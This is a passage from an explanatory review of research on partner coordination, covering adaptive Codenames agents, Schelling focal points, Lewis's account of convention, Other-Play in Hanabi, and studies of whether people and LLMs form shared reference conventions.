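A program can also adapt without identifying what kind of partner it has. Archibald and Brosnahan's program has seven ordinary Codenames programs with different embeddings to choose from. On each turn it picks one to give the hint or make the guesses, then records how well the turn went. They treated this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find which of several slot machines pays best.

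To compare turns, Archibald and Brosnahan rated each of the 36 possible outcomes. For example, finding two team cards with no mistake is worth 1.94, and hitting the assassin immediately is worth −9.74. They fitted the ratings to simulated matches so that the difference between two teams' average ratings predicts how often one would beat the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to winning about 73 percent of the time.

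The program then chooses the option with the highest value of

average rating + 0.5 × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of turns so far and n is how often it has used that option. The second term favors options it has hardly tried. Suppose that after 20 turns it has used GloVe 15 times, with an average of 1.5, and word2vec five times, with an average of 1.4. With natural logarithms, GloVe gets 1.72 and word2vec 1.79, so it gives word2vec another try.

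Each partnership lasted 50 games. With a word2vec giver, the adaptive guesser averaged 2.04, almost as good as the 2.08 of a word2vec guesser. The embedding that did best on average across all givers scored only 0.23 with the word2vec giver. When Archibald and Brosnahan removed word2vec from the options, the adaptive guesser fell to 0.20, and the best of the remaining embeddings would have scored only 0.36. The adaptive guesser can only choose among the embeddings it has, so it does poorly when none of them suits the giver.

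Adapting still helped givers when they had no matching embedding. Adaptive givers averaged 0.86 over all partners, compared with 0.63 for the best single embedding, a difference that corresponds to winning about 56 percent of matches. Adaptive guessers did slightly worse than the best single embedding. However, picking that embedding required knowing in advance how every embedding would do with every partner, which the adaptive program did not know at the start.

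Unlike Bayesian updating, the bandit method needs no theory of how a partner produces guesses, which makes it robust, but it uses less of the information in each guess. When a guesser picks RECEIPT after "slip", a Bayesian giver learns something about all the partner types it is considering, while the bandit program learns only about the option it used and any others that would have given the same hint.

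### Inferring a partner's background

The account by Hawkins and colleagues has one level for a partner and one for people in general. Groups could form a level in between. A British giver may say "boot" for the storage space of a car, and an American guesser who notices the giver's other British usages can use them to interpret the word. *Communicate to Play* describes a giver that infers its partner's background from the partner's guesses, without being told it.

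The models of different groups are versions of GloVe, each adjusted to the guesses of some of the players in Cultural Codes. A model trained on players with graduate degrees predicted 59.9 percent of the guesses by other such players, compared with 50.7 percent for a model trained on everyone else. Grouping players by age did not help. For players under 30, the model trained on their own age group did slightly worse than the one trained on older players, so the interactive tests used education.

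After each guess, the giver updates a score for every group:

new score = β × old score + (1 − β) × the chance that this group would make the guess

The giver then chooses its clue for the type of guesser with the highest score, using an RSA calculation with a penalty for words the guesser must avoid. If β is 0.5 and both scores start at 0.5, the RECEIPT guess from the earlier example changes them to 0.3 and 0.6. The second type leads, as it would under Bayes' rule, but by less as guesses accumulate. After five such guesses, Bayes' rule would favor the second type by 16,807 to 1, while the ratio of these scores can never exceed 7 to 1. The giver can therefore change its mind quickly, but a single strange guess could also change it.

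On a fixed set of 100 boards, this giver won more games than givers that used RSA with a single group, both with a guesser trained on players with at most an associate degree and with Llama 2 7B, a small LLM from 2023. In the first test, however, the giver had models only of players with bachelor's and graduate degrees. It did better by switching between these models than by keeping to either one, although neither matched the guesser's group. The gain therefore doesn't show that it had worked out the guesser's education. *Communicate to Play* warns against relying heavily on demographic groups, which can turn into stereotypes.

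### Later work

The partners in these 2024 adaptive experiments were all programs. People may be harder to learn, because they change their strategy, get tired, and try to adapt to the giver while the giver adapts to them. Bills and colleagues said the next step was to test with people.

More recent Codenames research has mostly used LLMs, which don't keep an explicit list of partner types. The 2026 study by Deshpande and colleagues trained its givers with a single unchanging guesser, so they never had to infer what kind of partner they had. In the games from *Beneath the Surface*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could have learned about each other, but they showed almost no sign of learning which stories they shared. A simple Bayesian giver with two partner types, one who knows the stories and one who doesn't, might have told the two apart after a few hints.

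## Coordinating with a partner one has never met

A giver with a new guesser has no earlier mistakes to learn from and no pact like "the ice skater" to use. Yet strangers can often coordinate, even without exchanging any hints.

### Schelling's questions

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling sent people puzzles in which they had to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. In one, they had to meet someone in New York City when neither person knew where the other would go. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. People also did well on more abstract questions. The match rates can be calculated from the counts Schelling published in 1960.

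| Task | Most common answer | Gave this answer | Two respondents match | Two random answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 75% | 50% |
| Mark one of 16 squares | Upper left | 24 of 41 | At least 34% | 6% |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 each | 36 of 41 | At least 77% | 1% (whole dollars) |

The sample was small and informal, but luck can't explain results like these. A focal point helps people coordinate because it stands out, so they choose it expecting others to choose it too. Simply predicting the partner can't explain the results, because the partner is trying to predict you.

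A focal point usually has to be unique. One of Schelling's maps had a single house and many crossroads. The 11 people who chose the house would all have met, but the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

### Salience and payoffs

An option can stand out because it pays best, but *Focal Points and Payoff Information* points out that salience often comes from labels that don't affect the payoffs. "Heads" pays no more than "tails", so a theory based only on payoffs can't explain why most people say "heads".

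Salience can even outweigh a better payoff. In another of Schelling's games, player A gets $3 and player B $2 if both say heads, the amounts are reversed if both say tails, and neither gets anything if their answers differ. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's said heads. Heads was the better choice for a B because, against those A's, it earned an average of 16/22 × $2 = $1.45, compared with 6/22 × $3 = $0.82 for tails.

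### How precedent creates a convention

Successfully coordinating once makes the same choice stand out the next time. David Lewis built his account of convention on this idea. In Oberlin, Ohio, where he grew up, the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, so one had to call while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back.

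In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity is a convention in a group that keeps facing the same coordination problem if:

1. everyone conforms to it,
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform, and
3. everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do.

He later added the requirement of common knowledge. His term covers any behavior, not only signals, and applies to groups as small as two people, so some pacts would also count. *Convention for One* (2026) says this account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, but argues that one person can also have a convention, by coordinating with their own past and future selves.

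A single precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose you called a friend yesterday, the line went dead, and you reconnected by calling back. Today the friend calls you and the line goes dead again. "You call back" and "the original caller calls back" both fit what worked yesterday, but today the first rule means you should call and the second means your friend should. More examples usually settle which pattern to follow.

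Strangers can coordinate by precedent without having seen the same examples. Two American drivers who have never met can each expect the other to keep right, because each has seen thousands of other cars do so. Word meanings can work in the same way. Because precedent requires no explicit agreement, it helps explain how language could rest on convention, even though people could hardly have agreed on the first words without already having a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow.

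### Salience varies between people

Grand Central was an obvious choice mainly for the people Schelling asked. He explained to Aaron Steelman in *Thomas Schelling* (2005) that many were Yale students at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples often met in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. When Schelling asked later students the same question, they "almost never" gave that answer.

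If salience varies this much, calling an option salient may explain little. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* by giving each player a function that scores how much every option stands out. If one player's function scores X far above Y and the other's does the reverse, the two have no focal point. Strangers therefore need at least communal common ground to have one.

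Explaining coordination by salience would be circular if the only evidence that an option is salient were that people coordinated on it. Researchers can avoid this by asking separately what people choose when they have no reason to match. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options with three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner.

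### Language models and focal points

Aharon and colleagues gave the same 14 questions from each city to more than 20 LLMs. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table shows how often two answers matched, as a multiple of the rate expected from random choice, so 1 means no better than chance. The Llama column pools answers from three 70-billion-parameter models and the Qwen column from two 72-billion-parameter models, all from 2024.

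| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | | | |
| Pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Match a partner, with culture prompt | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| **Nottingham** | | | |
| Pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Match a partner, with culture prompt | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

On these averages, the models did about as well as people or better. But much of their success had little to do with coordination, because they matched nearly as often when matching wasn't the goal. People made different choices when free to pick anything and agreed much more when they were rewarded for it.

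Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B (2025), the mixture still held up in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better in Nottingham. Several Nottingham questions show why:

| Options | People's usual choice | Models' usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
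| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first in the list |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

On the question about prizes, two people gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, while two model answers matched 54 percent of the time. Extra reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option, which is a poor rule when the partner may see the list in a different order.

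The "culture prompt" told the model that it and its partner were from the city in question. Models then chose Saturday night so consistently that their answers matched about 95 percent of the time. The prompt did not help on the Florida question. A different prompt, recommending the option least like the others, raised the match rate on that question to 57 percent, close to people's 58 percent. But the models now agreed on Ontario, the only option outside the United States, so they would have failed to match a human partner.

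Aharon and colleagues also mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's. In Nottingham, the score for matching a partner was 0.87 lower in the mixture than among people alone, or about 1.31. If half the answers came from each side, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two model answers and half are one of each. People score 2.18 with each other, and the model's answers should match each other at least as often as chance, so a person paired with the model can score at most x, where

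0.25 × 2.18 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5x = 1.31

This gives x = 1.03, which means a person and the model would match about as often as two people choosing at random, or less. With the culture prompt, the mixture was still 0.49 below people alone.

This result is partly due to the instructions. The standard prompt described the model's partner as another LLM, so the model had no reason to choose what people would. The culture prompt also changed the partner to a human from Nottingham, so some of the improvement may come from that change rather than from thinking about culture.

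The same study included a bargaining game in which two players separately decide who gets each disk on a board and lose points for every disk on which they disagree. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with people's recorded choices, the two sides together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearest player earned 66. Distance is evidently a focal point that people and programs can share.

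The main analysis covers models from 2024 and 2025. Aharon and colleagues also ran the city questions on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only as a supplement, so the detailed results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Trying to say the same word

Schelling's players had only one attempt. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, studied a game in which strangers can keep trying. Two players each write down any word and reveal it at the same time. They then write new words, without repeating any, until both write the same one. In one game, a person and OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) got there in seven rounds:

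| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sunshine | stairs | step | dark | loft | hatch | door |
| GPT-4o | cellar | rays | basement | ladder | shadow | attic | door |

In the second round, the person moved towards "cellar" while the model moved towards "sunshine", so they passed each other. The game goes better if one player stays put and the other approaches, or if both aim for the middle. Players therefore have to coordinate on a strategy as well as a word.

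Twenty people in the UK played with each other and with GPT-4o, for up to 16 rounds per game.

| | Person and person | Person and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Games analyzed | 89 | 139 |
| Found the same word | 78% | 72% |
| Average rounds needed | 6.4 | 8.4 |

The difference in success could easily be due to chance, but the difference in speed is statistically significant. The researchers told people whether their partner was a human or an AI, giving false information in half of the games, but what they said made no clear difference.

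With GPT-4o, people chose words less closely related to their partner's last word. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model choosing words closer to theirs and waited for it to match them. That is plausible, but if people were waiting, their words should also have been closer to their own previous words, and they were not significantly closer. GPT-4o may also have been harder to match because it uses a somewhat different vocabulary.

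### The lever game

GPT-4o and its human partners had never practiced together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why even AI agents that train together can still fail with new partners. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

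Two copies that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 point every time. Another pair, trained separately, may settle on a different one. If each pair is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, agents from different pairs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average.

The lever that pays less is the better choice for strangers, by the following argument:

1. The nine better levers differ only in their labels, and the players have no shared labels.
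2. Any reasoning that leads one player to a particular lever among the nine could just as well lead the other player to a different one. Aiming for 1 point therefore amounts to choosing among nine levers at random.
3. Both players can identify the tenth lever by its payoff, so they can both choose it and earn 0.9.

Other-Play builds this argument into training. Instead of the strategy that earns the most in self-play, an agent learns the strategy π that maximizes

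average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the expected score and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping levers 3 and 7. If an agent pulls one of the nine levers with total probability q, its score is q²/9 + 0.9(1 − q)². This is 0.11 when q is 1 and 0.9 when q is 0, and lower than 0.9 everywhere in between, so the agent learns to pull the tenth lever.

Hu and colleagues prove that when one player uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. But the tenth lever, which Other-Play chooses, earns nothing with a stranger who always goes for 1 point. If the stranger pulls the tenth lever with probability r and otherwise chooses among the other nine at random, pulling it is better only when 0.9r > (1 − r)/9, that is, when r is above about 11 percent.

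People may not reason this way. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, had people play games with three ways to coordinate, two of them equivalent. The odd one out was always the best choice for the pair as a team. People were less likely to reason their way to it when the other two would have paid everyone more, as the nine levers do. Real levers also have positions, so people might all choose the leftmost. But to beat 0.9, they would have to match more than 90 percent of the time, far more often than Schelling's respondents did with the 16 squares.

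Two players can fail to coordinate even if both use Other-Play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Both rules are optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will not match a partner who switches.

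### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the team has to play each color in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Hints are limited, and each one can only name a color or a number and point out all of a partner's cards that match it. The team loses a life whenever someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends after three mistakes.

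Agents that train together often give hints secret meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of "blue" meaning "play your leftmost card". Hu and colleagues studied one mismatched pair in which the giver used a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but the guesser took it to mean "play your second card".

Hanabi plays the same when its colors are swapped, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to arrange the five colors. Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random arrangement in every training game. A secret meaning for "blue" no longer works if one agent's blue is the other's red. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods and tested them in self-play and in cross-play with other agents trained by the same method. The extra task in the table was to predict whether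 a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45 percent and 85 percent of games, respectively. The difference is large for such a small test. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so its score with near-copies poorly predicted how it would do with people.

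Shuffling the colors does not remove every secret meaning. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are arranged. Other-Play also requires knowing a game's symmetries in advance, and finding them can be very hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training a chain of agents, each of which learns to play with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, scoring below 2.5 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues succeeded by training all the levels at the same time, and their agents performed competitively with unfamiliar partners, including a program that imitates human play.

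*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) had agents learn symmetries that go beyond swapping colors. These agents averaged about 23.6 points, close to the maximum, with partners whose strategies were transformed copies of their own. However, a transformed copy is still much easier to predict than a person. LLMs play Hanabi without this kind of joint training, and the mixed teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) did not collapse as the standard agents of 2020 did.

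## Whether people and AI models form conventions together

In 2026, several research teams tested whether pacts like "the ice skater" also develop when one or both partners are LLMs that take images as well as text. Most of these studies call these names "conventions", although only the two partners use them.

### People and GPT-5 in the tangram task

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. They ran the model in October 2025. Each pair played five rounds of ten turns with the same ten tangrams, and each tangram was the target once per round. The partners alternated as giver and guesser. The guesser could not ask questions, but after every turn both partners saw the target and the guesser's choice. The researchers did not tell the 109 students whether their partner was a person.

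| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last round | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, last round | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Overlap with the previous description, last round | 0.43 | about twice as high | 0.30 |
| Descriptions that compare the figure to something | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Descriptions of its geometry | 12% | 38% | 23% |
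| Descriptions that do both | 13% | 57% | 52% |

Overlap is the number of words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of distinct words the two contain together. "The ice skater" and "ice skater with one leg up" share two of seven words, so their overlap is 0.29.

The human pairs started with 20 words per description and ended with 6. The copies of GPT-5 barely shortened theirs, from 58 words to 56, but their accuracy improved much faster, reaching 86 percent in the second round. Their poor start is surprising, because two copies share all their associations. GPT-5 was apparently bad at matching even descriptions like its own to a figure. The feedback probably made up for this, because if the giver repeats nearly the same 56 words, the guesser only has to look up which figure they described last time.

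Mixed pairs started at almost the same accuracy and got the same feedback, but improved far less. The person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. They told it to say what the figures resembled, to keep its descriptions very short and to shorten them as the game went on. They adjusted these instructions in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked like people's. For example, one description started as "leaping dancer" followed by details about the head, arms and leg, and ended as "leaping dancer".

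With these instructions, mixed pairs used about as few words as human pairs, and 59 percent of the people thought GPT-5 was human. Accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and overlap stayed well below those of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same instructions were brief and very accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form a pact belongs to a pair, not an individual.

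### People and GPT-5.2 with baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the giver saw photographs of 12 baskets in a particular order and had to help the guesser put them in that order. The guesser's set also included a few baskets that weren't among the giver's 12. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles and could chat as much as they liked. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

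| Giver | Guesser | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |

Only the human pairs improved. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a rabbit-shaped basket, and another called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time". When GPT-5.2 gave descriptions to a person, accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round. At that rate, it would have gone from 85 percent to about 40 percent by the fourth round.

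Part of this collapse came from GPT-5.2 losing track of which basket to describe, not from its wording. After the first round, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or picked the wrong basket, so even a person who understood the description perfectly would put the wrong basket in that place. In one game, GPT-5.2 described a basket that the guesser had placed earlier. When the guesser pointed this out, GPT-5.2 replied that this was correct for the current position too.

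GPT-5.2 also kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. People who asked it questions sometimes seemed to give up. People who guessed for GPT-5.2 rated how much the collaboration improved over time at 2.12 on a 5-point scale, while those who guessed for another person rated it at 4.88.

When a person was the giver, the main problem was effort, as these pairs used more words and turns than any others. GPT-5.2 often asked the giver to confirm things that were already clear, such as whether a rabbit basket with red eyes was the one with little feet. The person in that game eventually began mentioning the feet in the description.

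### Pairs of different models

Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. The table shows the percentage of baskets placed correctly in each round.

| Giver | Guesser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
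| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

This looks like the gap between self-play and cross-play, but the figures for mixed models come from at most two games each. The pairs with Claude also did badly in the first round, before they had any shared history to use, so a failure to build on earlier rounds can't explain that result.

Another small follow-up raises a doubt about the main result. When Zeng and colleagues turned on GPT-5.2's reasoning, pairs of copies got 92 to 100 percent of the baskets right in the last round, compared with 77 percent without it. They see no evidence of growing common ground, because accuracy went up and down from round to round. But accuracy also didn't decline steadily, as it had in the main experiment. The follow-up is too small to resolve the doubt, since it had only one or two games per setting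 and one basket changes a single game's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

### Why the studies disagree about pairs of copies

Pairs of GPT-5 rose to 99 percent accuracy, while pairs of GPT-5.2 got steadily worse. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus extras for the guesser |
| Roles | Alternating | Fixed |
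| Could the guesser ask questions? | No | Yes |
| Feedback for people | After every turn | After every round |
| Images from earlier rounds | Stayed in the model's input | Removed from the model's input |
| Model's reasoning | Low | Off |

Using tangrams doesn't guarantee success. *TRACE* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78 to 96 percent over six rounds with tangrams. Pairs of five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no comparable improvement.

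Members of both teams then worked together on the disagreement. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. The games kept the baskets and fixed roles but had five rounds. The images from all earlier rounds stayed in the models' input, with right placements marked in green and wrong ones in red.

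In half of the games, the models had instructions to be "concise but informative", much as in the original basket study. In the other half, the giver had instructions to use only one or two words in later rounds, much as in Jones and colleagues' second experiment.

Accuracy was high with both sets of instructions, but the conversations differed greatly in length. With the general advice, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and neither model's conversations got much shorter over time. The direct order cut these averages by 63 and 76 percent, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, with names like "tall cylinder", and the guesser placed 97.5 percent of them correctly. GPT-5.2's descriptions also got shorter, but its accuracy in the last round was lower, at 92.5 percent.

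Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because their instructions differed. This explanation is plausible for length, but it can't account for the difference in accuracy. Accuracy was high with both sets of instructions, and the GPT-5 pairs of Jones and colleagues had reached 99 percent without being told to be brief.

The missing images better explain the falling accuracy. In the original basket study, GPT-5.2 could reread everything the partners had written, but it couldn't see which basket each description had referred to. People could remember the baskets, and they reviewed their mistakes between rounds. Without the images, a long record of old descriptions may have distracted the model more than it helped, especially because the order of the baskets changed every round.

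The new experiment doesn't prove this, because it also changed how the guesser saw its progress and did not include the old setup for comparison. A direct test would run the same game with and without the earlier images and change nothing else. It would also need human partners, since better memory may help two copies of the same model much more than it helps a person and a model.

### Comparing partners with people who never met

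High overlap between two partners' words doesn't show that they have a pact. Anyone who describes a green crown-shaped figure is likely to say "green" and "crown". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated the two with pseudo-pairs, which combine speakers who never played together:

1. Take a round from one real pair.
2. Find a round from another pair with the same target, at about the same point in the game. The rounds should also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
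3. Treat a speaker from each round as if they had been partners. Both have described the figure before, but not to each other.
4. Compare how often the speakers share wording in real pairs and in pseudo-pairs.

Shared wording should be about as common in pseudo-pairs as in real pairs if it comes from the figure, and less common in pseudo-pairs if partners worked it out together.

Wang and colleagues compared 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken tangram games with 45 pairs of GPT-5 players, which played by text with reasoning set to high. In the human games, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used. The odds of such shared wording were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs, so a rate of 20 percent in real pairs would correspond to about 3.5 percent in pseudo-pairs. The real GPT-5 pairs had shared wording 97.9 percent of the time, and the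 GPT-5 pseudo-pairs 98.2 percent.

People used words they had settled on with a particular partner, such as "the batman". GPT-5 produced much the same long description whether or not the speakers had a history together.

This doesn't fully rule out pacts between the models, because the measure would have been at nearly 100 percent with or without a few private names. A GPT-5 turn was about 59 words or word fragments long, compared with 7 for people, and a single shared expression was enough to count. Wang and colleagues also measured how much shared wording each round contained. Real GPT-5 pairs scored modestly higher than pseudo-pairs on this measure, so their shared history may have had a small effect.

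The models also had fewer chances to develop names. Their games ended as soon as a giver revealed the target's label, so a pair of models mentioned each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. But people were already shortening their descriptions the second time they mentioned a figure, while GPT-5's descriptions had changed little by then.

The way rounds were matched may also have exaggerated the human result somewhat. The two rounds had to be about exactly the same piece for GPT-5, but for people the pieces only needed the same outline and could differ in color or size, which gives two speakers less reason to use the same words. This probably doesn't account for most of such a large difference.

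### Training models to shorten their descriptions

Models can learn to form something closer to a human pact. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, as a giver in games with a simulated guesser. Each game went through the same four images five times. At each turn, the giver wrote four descriptions, and the guesser tried each one. Training then favored the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or failed.

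Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 3 words, and the guesser finds the image only with the first and third. The 7-word description is the shortest success, so the training makes it more likely relative to the other three. Because the giver can see the earlier turns, it can learn that a few words are enough once the guesser knows which image they refer to.

The researchers then tested the trained giver with people. Over the course of a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter and its success rate rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. People also responded faster as the games went on.

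Vaduguru and colleagues found that the reward had to include both success and brevity. When they rewarded only success, people guessed more accurately, but messages got 7 percent longer over a game. When they rewarded only brevity, a GPT-5-mini guesser did little better than chance with the photographs.

It's encouraging that training with a simulated guesser carried over to people, but the test was easier than the ones that mixed pairs had failed. The guesser chose from only four images and could not ask questions, and the model was always the giver. Before training the tangram model, Vaduguru and colleagues also had to use human-written descriptions to adjust how it processed images.

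Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used examples of human conversation instead of games. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once and trained two small models, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8b, on two kinds of comparison. When a character mentioned something again, the training favored the short form in the script over repeating the original phrase. For a first mention, it favored the full phrase, so that the model wouldn't use the short form before its partner could know it.

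In a text-only game, the trained Gemma and Llama models described one of four everyday objects without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini guessed which one they meant. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages shrank from 42 characters to 31 and Llama's from 48 to 42, while accuracy improved. Before training, the models often used more characters as the game went on. The training hardly affected their scores on a test of general ability.

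People still did much better in this game, ending with descriptions of about 17 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5 percent of human givers who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the instructions required it. Hua and colleagues also point out that their models learned a pattern from the scripts and don't compare the effort a message takes with its chance of success. A model that has only learned to shorten its messages might keep doing so when a confused partner needs more detail.

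### Why mixed pairs do badly

One explanation is that people get tired of typing 50 words and look for something shorter, while an LLM has no such incentive unless its training or instructions supply one. The training experiments support this as an explanation of why models stay verbose, but it doesn't explain the errors of mixed pairs. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, these pairs were as brief as human pairs and still made many more mistakes. Long messages don't necessarily confuse people either. Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded one giver only for success and another for brevity as well, and people guessed correctly more often with the first.

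A second possibility is that people and models see the figures differently. If GPT-5 sees a large triangle above a small square where a person sees a skater, they have little common ground for agreeing on a description. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) provides some evidence. It tested newer models on descriptions that people had written for each other, taken from games in which people had done well. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate each model was than people.

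| Guesser | Tangrams | Baskets used by Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 (could be chance) | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.0 | 22.6 |

OpenAI's models from 2026 still had great difficulty with human descriptions of tangrams, which probably explains much of why mixed pairs with GPT-5 started badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to human accuracy, so a person might do much better with Gemini than with GPT-5. But none of these studies paired people with Gemini in a repeated game or tested the leading models of late 2026.

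In the first round, two copies of GPT-5 misunderstood each other as often as mixed pairs did, but a single round of feedback fixed most of these misunderstandings. Mixed pairs saw the same kind of feedback and still failed to catch up, so a different view of the figures also can't explain their results. The copies probably did better because they could match a description to a nearly identical earlier one. People reword and shorten their descriptions, so GPT-5 would have had to recognize the new version, and few people can remember a 50-word description of triangles well enough to match it to GPT-5's next one.

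The remaining explanation is that models don't keep track of what works with a particular partner. Jones and colleagues found that givers usually kept more of a description if the last guess had been correct. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself, but not clearly with a person. Under the instructions to be more humanlike, it kept more of its successful descriptions, but mixed pairs still lagged behind, so ignoring past success can explain at most part of the problem.

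In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe a plainer failure to keep track of a partner's corrections. Forty people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In one game, the person told GPT-4.1 to turn a cream-colored piece 90 degrees. In a later puzzle, GPT-4.1 again placed the piece without turning it, and the person had to repeat the correction. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, and the partners shared fewer and fewer terms for the pieces.

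People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 used identification numbers that at first only it could see, and people adopted them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0".

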